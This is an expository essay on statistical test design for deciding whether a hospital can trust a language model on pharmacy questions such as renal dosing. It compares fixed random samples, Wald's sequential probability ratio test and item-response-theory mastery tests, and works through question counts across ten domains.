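For factual recall, how often a fact appears in the training text may predict a question's difficulty for a model better than any exam-based measure. The maximum dose of one painkiller may appear thousands of times, and that of another in only a few specialist documents. The closest test of this is Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' geography task, in which models had to name the largest city within a certain distance of a given place. The measure of difficulty was the city's popularity. Models did better on popular cities but still made mistakes on the easiest questions.

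Popularity only approximates frequency in the training text, and the task requires some reasoning about distance, so the result supports the idea but doesn't establish it for drug facts. Developers seldom publish that text, but a hospital could use the number of prescriptions for each drug as a rough proxy. If a model's accuracy fell steadily from common drugs to rare ones, the pharmacist could use a threshold such as "drugs prescribed at least this often", which is easier to apply to a new question than a difficulty of −0.46. The threshold would still fail in some cases, such as when the recommended dose of a common drug has changed and the old dose appears in the training text far more often than the new one.

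## How many questions a per-domain threshold takes

A few dozen adaptive questions can place a model on an ability scale, but a pharmacist needs to decide whether to trust it on one kind of question. Suppose a hospital wants to rely on a model for routine renal dosing if it gets 95% of those questions right, and to reject it if it gets only 90% right, which would mean twice as many mistakes. The hospital accepts a 5% risk of passing a model whose true accuracy is 90% and a 5% risk of failing one whose true accuracy is 95%. Either decision is acceptable for a model in between.

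### Counting right answers

The hospital can draw a random sample of a fixed size and count the errors. In a sample of n questions, the percentage right varies around the true accuracy p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.300/√n for the 90% model and 0.218/√n for the 95% model. About 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, and another 5% lies that far below. The pass mark for the sample must therefore be 1.645 standard deviations above 90% and 1.645 below 95%, which gives

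1.645 × (0.300 + 0.218) / √n = 0.05

The test needs n = 290 questions. The pass mark is 92.9%, so the model passes if it makes no more than 20 errors. Distinguishing 92.5% from 95% with the same risks takes about 1,000 questions.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

A fixed sample wastes questions on models that are obviously good or bad. The sequential probability ratio test avoids this. The mathematician Abraham Wald designed it for quality control in factories and published it in the 1940s. *A Comparison of Adaptive, Sequential, and Conventional Testing Strategies for Mastery Decisions* (Kingsbury and Weiss, 1980) illustrates it with an inspector who draws light bulbs from a shipment until the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the shipment.

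After each answer, the tester adds a number to a running total. The number is the logarithm of how much more probable that answer is from a 95% model than from a 90% one:

right answer: ln(0.95/0.90) = +0.054

wrong answer: ln(0.05/0.10) = −0.693

With a 5% risk of error either way, the model passes when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and fails when it reaches −2.94. (The 0.95 and 0.05 come from the accepted risks; the better model's accuracy is also 0.95 by coincidence.) One wrong answer cancels about 13 right ones. A model that makes no mistakes passes after 55 questions, and a model that makes one passes after 69. A model that gets the first five questions wrong fails.

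The average test length is roughly the average final total divided by the average change per question. For a 95% model, the total rises by an average of 0.95 × 0.054 − 0.05 × 0.693 = 0.0167 per question. It ends at 2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in the other 5%, which averages 2.65, so the test takes about 2.65/0.0167, or 159 questions. For a 90% model, the total falls by an average of 0.0207 per question, and the test takes about 128 questions. Real tests run slightly longer because the last answer usually carries the total a little past the limit.

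Models far from the pass mark need much less testing. A model with an accuracy of 80% fails after a little over 30 questions on average, and one with 99% passes after about 63. A model at 92.8% takes the longest, about 230 questions on average, because its total tends neither to rise nor to fall. Some of its tests will run well past 290, so Kingsbury and Weiss have the tester choose a maximum length in advance.

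### The same decision with item response theory

Suppose the routine questions all have the same difficulty b, a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. Under the two-parameter curve, a model that answers 90% of them correctly has an ability ln 9, or 2.20, above b, and one that answers 95% correctly has an ability ln 19, or 2.94, above b. The test now has to distinguish two abilities that differ by about 0.75.

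The pass mark is halfway between the two abilities, 0.37 from each. For a 5% risk of error, that distance must equal 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error has to be about 0.23. This requires a total information of 1/0.227², or 19.4. An item the model has a 50% chance of getting right provides 0.25, so the test needs 78 such items, slightly more than a quarter of the 290 in a random sample.

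This number is fairly robust. It doesn't depend on the items' discrimination, as long as they all share the same value, because steeper items provide more information but also bring the two abilities closer together. If half the routine questions were one unit easier than average and half one unit harder, 71 matched items would be enough. Guessing matters more, since with four-option questions throughout, the test would need about 119 items even if every item had the best difficulty for the model.

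The test could also use the routine questions themselves. An item the model gets right 90% of the time provides only 0.09 units of information, so the test would need 215 of them. At 95%, each item provides 0.0475 units, and the test would need 408. Simple counting takes 290. IRT therefore saves nothing when the model nearly always gets the questions right, and all of the saving comes from asking harder questions instead.

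In practice, adaptive selection can lose its advantage before a test reaches 78 items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared how well adaptive and random selection predicted a model's score on a full safety benchmark. With ten items, adaptive selection had 18% to 34% less error on three benchmarks. With 25 items, it had 4% to 21% less. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longer for a composite of all eight, where random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones. The benchmarks tested refusals and truthfulness rather than medical knowledge, but the comparison is still relevant because a hospital's pass mark is also a score over a whole set of questions.

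### What hard questions can't show about easy ones

The 78 matched questions may include none about routine dosing, because the test infers success on routine questions from the assumed curve. That curve approaches 100% as questions get easier, so it can't represent a model that handles difficult cases but occasionally misreads a unit.

Suppose such slips spoil 7% of the answers the model would otherwise get right, whatever the difficulty. Its true curve then has a ceiling of 93%:

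P = 0.93 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Suppose the model's ability is 3.5 above the routine questions. It gets 90.3% of them right, and no increase in ability could bring its accuracy above 93%. On harder items, though, slips hardly affect the estimate. The adaptive test settles on items that the model gets right half the time, and the ceiling makes these only 0.15 units easier than they would otherwise be. The test therefore estimates an ability 3.35 above the routine questions, which the ordinary curve converts into an accuracy of 97%. This estimate is more than three standard errors above the pass mark, so the model passes almost every time.

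An analyst could fit a curve with a ceiling, but can estimate a model's ceiling only from easy questions. The filter Li and colleagues apply in ATLAS removes the questions on which slips would be most visible.

There is some evidence against a general ceiling. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a slip parameter to each item did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters on any of their eight benchmarks. But they estimated each item's parameter across up to 192 models, so a single model that misses easy questions would barely affect it. OpenAI's codex-mini made errors on MEDIRT's easiest questions, and an exception like that matters to a hospital considering the model.

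A short check on routine questions would catch many such cases. If a model answers 29 in a row correctly, the hospital can reject an accuracy of 90% or less, since a 90% model would do this less than 5% of the time. The model with slips would fail the check about 95% of the time. These questions could serve as the compulsory basic set that Zheng and colleagues propose for medical tests.

But the check is too strict for many good models. A model with 95% accuracy would fail it 77% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy would fail it a quarter of the time. To give a 95% model a fair chance of passing, the hospital has to allow some errors and ask more questions, using either the 290-question sample or Wald's test. The 78 harder questions then add nothing to the decision about routine dosing, though they still help show how far beyond routine dosing the model can cope.

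### Why strong models take longer

The figure of 78 also assumes that the bank has enough questions the model gets right half the time, which may not be true for strong models. In the Peking study, Qwen2.5-7B, with an ability of 0.10 on the full bank, needed 23 items to reach a standard error of 0.316, while OpenAI's o1, with an ability of 2.25, needed 73.

The hardest question in that bank has a difficulty of 1.44, and most are close to zero. The adaptive test worked as intended for Qwen, which got ten of its 23 questions right. But o1 got 66 of its 73 right, or 90%, because the bank had no questions hard enough for it. At an ability of 2.25, an average question provides about a third as much information as it does at 0.10.

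A standard error of 0.23 takes even more questions. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, a limit of 0.316 took 58 adaptive items on average, and a limit of 0.224 took 149. The required information roughly doubles, but the test becomes 2.6 times as long because it uses its best items early. o1 would need roughly 170 questions to reach 0.23, based on the information an average item provides. Newer models are stronger than o1, so the hospital would have to write harder questions to get close to 78, and enough models would have to answer those questions to calibrate them.

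### When there is little to choose from

ATLAS needed between 30 and 89 items on average, but it selected them from banks of 627 to 5,600. Luo and colleagues had far fewer to choose from in MEDIRT, where each medical topic had between 31 and 69 usable items after screening. That is fewer than the 78 items this decision requires even when every item is a perfect match.

Suppose the hospital asks every item in a topic, and the items provide half the maximum information on average because many are too easy or too hard. With 69 items, the test would make the wrong decision about 14% of the time for a model whose true accuracy is 90% or 95%. With 31 items, it would be wrong about 23% of the time. An adaptive method can't improve a test that already uses every item in the bank.

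The number of questions a bank needs depends on how the test chooses them. Thompson (2007) explains in *A Practitioner’s Guide for Variable-length Computerized Classification Testing* that matching questions to each test-taker requires a wide range of difficulties, while choosing questions for their information at the pass mark requires many near that point. For a hospital with a fixed standard, a bank concentrated near the pass mark would be easier to build.

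### Tests built for pass or fail

In psychology, a mastery test decides only whether someone has reached a standard. In 1969 Richard Ferguson applied Wald's method to students' answers, varying the length of the test but giving the items at random or in a fixed order. A decade later, Kingsbury and Weiss introduced an adaptive version that chose each item to be informative at the current ability estimate. The test ended when a confidence interval around the estimate lay entirely above or below the pass mark.

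The percentage right on adaptive items means little by itself, so Kingsbury and Weiss first convert the pass mark to an ability. They average the curves of all the items representing the subject to get the expected percentage right at each ability, then find the ability at which that percentage equals the pass mark. The conversion depends on the assumed curves, so a model with slips can pass this test too.

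Kingsbury and Weiss ran simulations with four kinds of item pool to compare a conventional test, Ferguson's method (which uses Wald's test) and their own adaptive test. Wald's test was the shortest on average. The adaptive test made more valid decisions in every condition, and its two kinds of error were more evenly balanced. They judged that the adaptive test gave the best combination of length and validity.

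Later versions combine the two ideas by keeping Wald's running total and using each item's own curve to calculate how probable an answer is at an ability just above the pass mark and at one just below. Many also choose the items that are most informative at the pass mark, which Thompson doesn't regard as truly adaptive because the choice ignores the test-taker's answers. Thompson (2010), in *Advanced Pass Fail Decisions*, reports that Wald's test with IRT is more efficient than confidence intervals.

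For the hospital's decision, the pass mark is an ability 2.57 above the routine questions, halfway between the two models. The better model answers 59% of questions of that difficulty correctly, and the worse model 41%. Wald's test would take about 38 such questions on average. A model two units above the pass mark would need only about ten, so strong models would no longer have the longest tests. Measuring ability precisely would take many more questions, because it continues long after the decision is obvious.

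This approach has two drawbacks. Every model would get mostly the same questions, so a leak would do more damage than in ATLAS, which draws questions from across the bank. The questions would also all be much harder than routine dosing, so the slip problem would remain. If the hospital instead runs Wald's test on the routine questions, it again needs an average of 130 to 160 questions, but the result no longer depends on the curve.

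The two risks can also differ. Kingsbury and Weiss note that they should reflect how serious each mistake is compared with the other. Wrongly passing a dosing model could harm patients, while wrongly failing one mostly wastes an opportunity. If the hospital lowers the risk of a wrong pass to 1% and leaves the other at 5%, a model that makes no errors has to answer 85 routine questions instead of 55, and the average for a 95% model rises from 159 to about 250.

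### Testing many domains at once

A hospital that tests ten domains has ten chances to make a mistake. If a model's true accuracy is 90% in all of them and each test has a 5% risk of wrongly passing it, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

The same arithmetic applies to good models. One with 95% accuracy everywhere would pass all ten tests only 60% of the time.

To keep the chance of any wrong pass below 5%, the hospital can allow a 0.5% risk in each of the ten domains. If it leaves the risk of a wrong fail at 5%, it needs a fixed random sample of about 512 questions per domain instead of 290, or about 128 matched items instead of 78. If it also cut the risk of a wrong fail to 0.5%, it would need about 712 random questions or 190 matched items per domain.

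Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how the hospital uses the results. Without it, a renal pharmacist who looks only at the renal result faces a 5% risk of a wrong pass, provided the hospital had planned to report that domain anyway. The correction matters when someone searches the ten results for domains where the model can work unsupervised, because any wrong pass then leads to unsupervised use in that domain.

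### A plan for ten domains

The table applies these calculations to ten domains. The lengths for matched items assume that each bank has enough matched items. The averages for early stopping are for models whose true accuracy is 90% or 95%. In the last two columns, the chance of any wrong pass across the ten domains is below 5%. The single scale produces only one decision, so its figures don't change.

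| Plan | Fixed length | Average with early stopping | Fixed length, corrected | Average with early stopping, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability scale | 78 | about 40 | 78 | about 40 |
| Separate ability in each domain | 780 | about 380 | 1,280 | 430 to 700 |
| Direct sampling in each domain | 2,900 | 1,300 to 1,600 | 5,100 | 1,400 to 2,900 |

**One ability scale.** The hospital calibrates questions from all ten domains together, asks 78 matched ones and calculates every domain's threshold from the same ability estimate. That is about eight questions per domain, far too few to detect a weak domain. Suppose the model's overall ability corresponds to 95% accuracy on routine questions, and its abilities in single domains vary around that level with a standard deviation of 0.44, as they would with a loading of 0.9. Its accuracy would then be below 90% in about one domain in 22, and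 the chance of at least one such domain among the ten would be 37%. With a loading of 0.76, that chance would be 74%.

**A separate ability in each domain.** The hospital builds ten banks, each with well over 78 questions near the pass mark, and has enough models answer them to estimate the curves. It then runs a mastery test in each domain. This can find a weak domain with about a quarter as many questions as direct sampling. If the banks are so easy that the model gets 90% of the questions right, the fixed-length total rises from 780 to about 2,150 and most of that reduction is lost. The hospital should add routine questions in each domain to check for slips, and a fair check takes as many questions as the next plan.

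**Direct sampling.** The hospital draws routine questions at random from its log in each domain and applies Wald's test, stopping at a maximum length if the result is still undecided. This needs no calibration. The history-based sampling of Wu and colleagues could shorten the fixed-length version. Their best gain without earlier results on the same benchmark was a factor of 1.32, which would reduce 2,900 questions to about 2,200. Their larger gains came with complete histories and much longer samples, and might not hold if a fourfold saving left only about 70 questions per domain.

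The number of questions matters less when a computer can mark the answers. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running a benchmark of 59,254 medical questions would cost about $1,475, or 2.5 cents a question. At that rate, 2,900 questions would cost about $72. A pharmacist who takes two minutes to mark each answer would need 97 hours to mark 2,900, and Wald's test cuts this to between 43 and 53 hours on average.

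The figures for direct sampling all concern one level of difficulty. A hospital looking for the hardest of seven levels at which the model is reliable could test the middle level first, then move up after a pass or down after a fail. This takes three decisions per domain, or 8,700 questions for ten domains with fixed-length tests. Wald's test would shorten the decisions at levels where the model is clearly good or clearly bad. An ability estimate covers all seven levels with the same 78 questions per domain, but only if the curve is right at each level.
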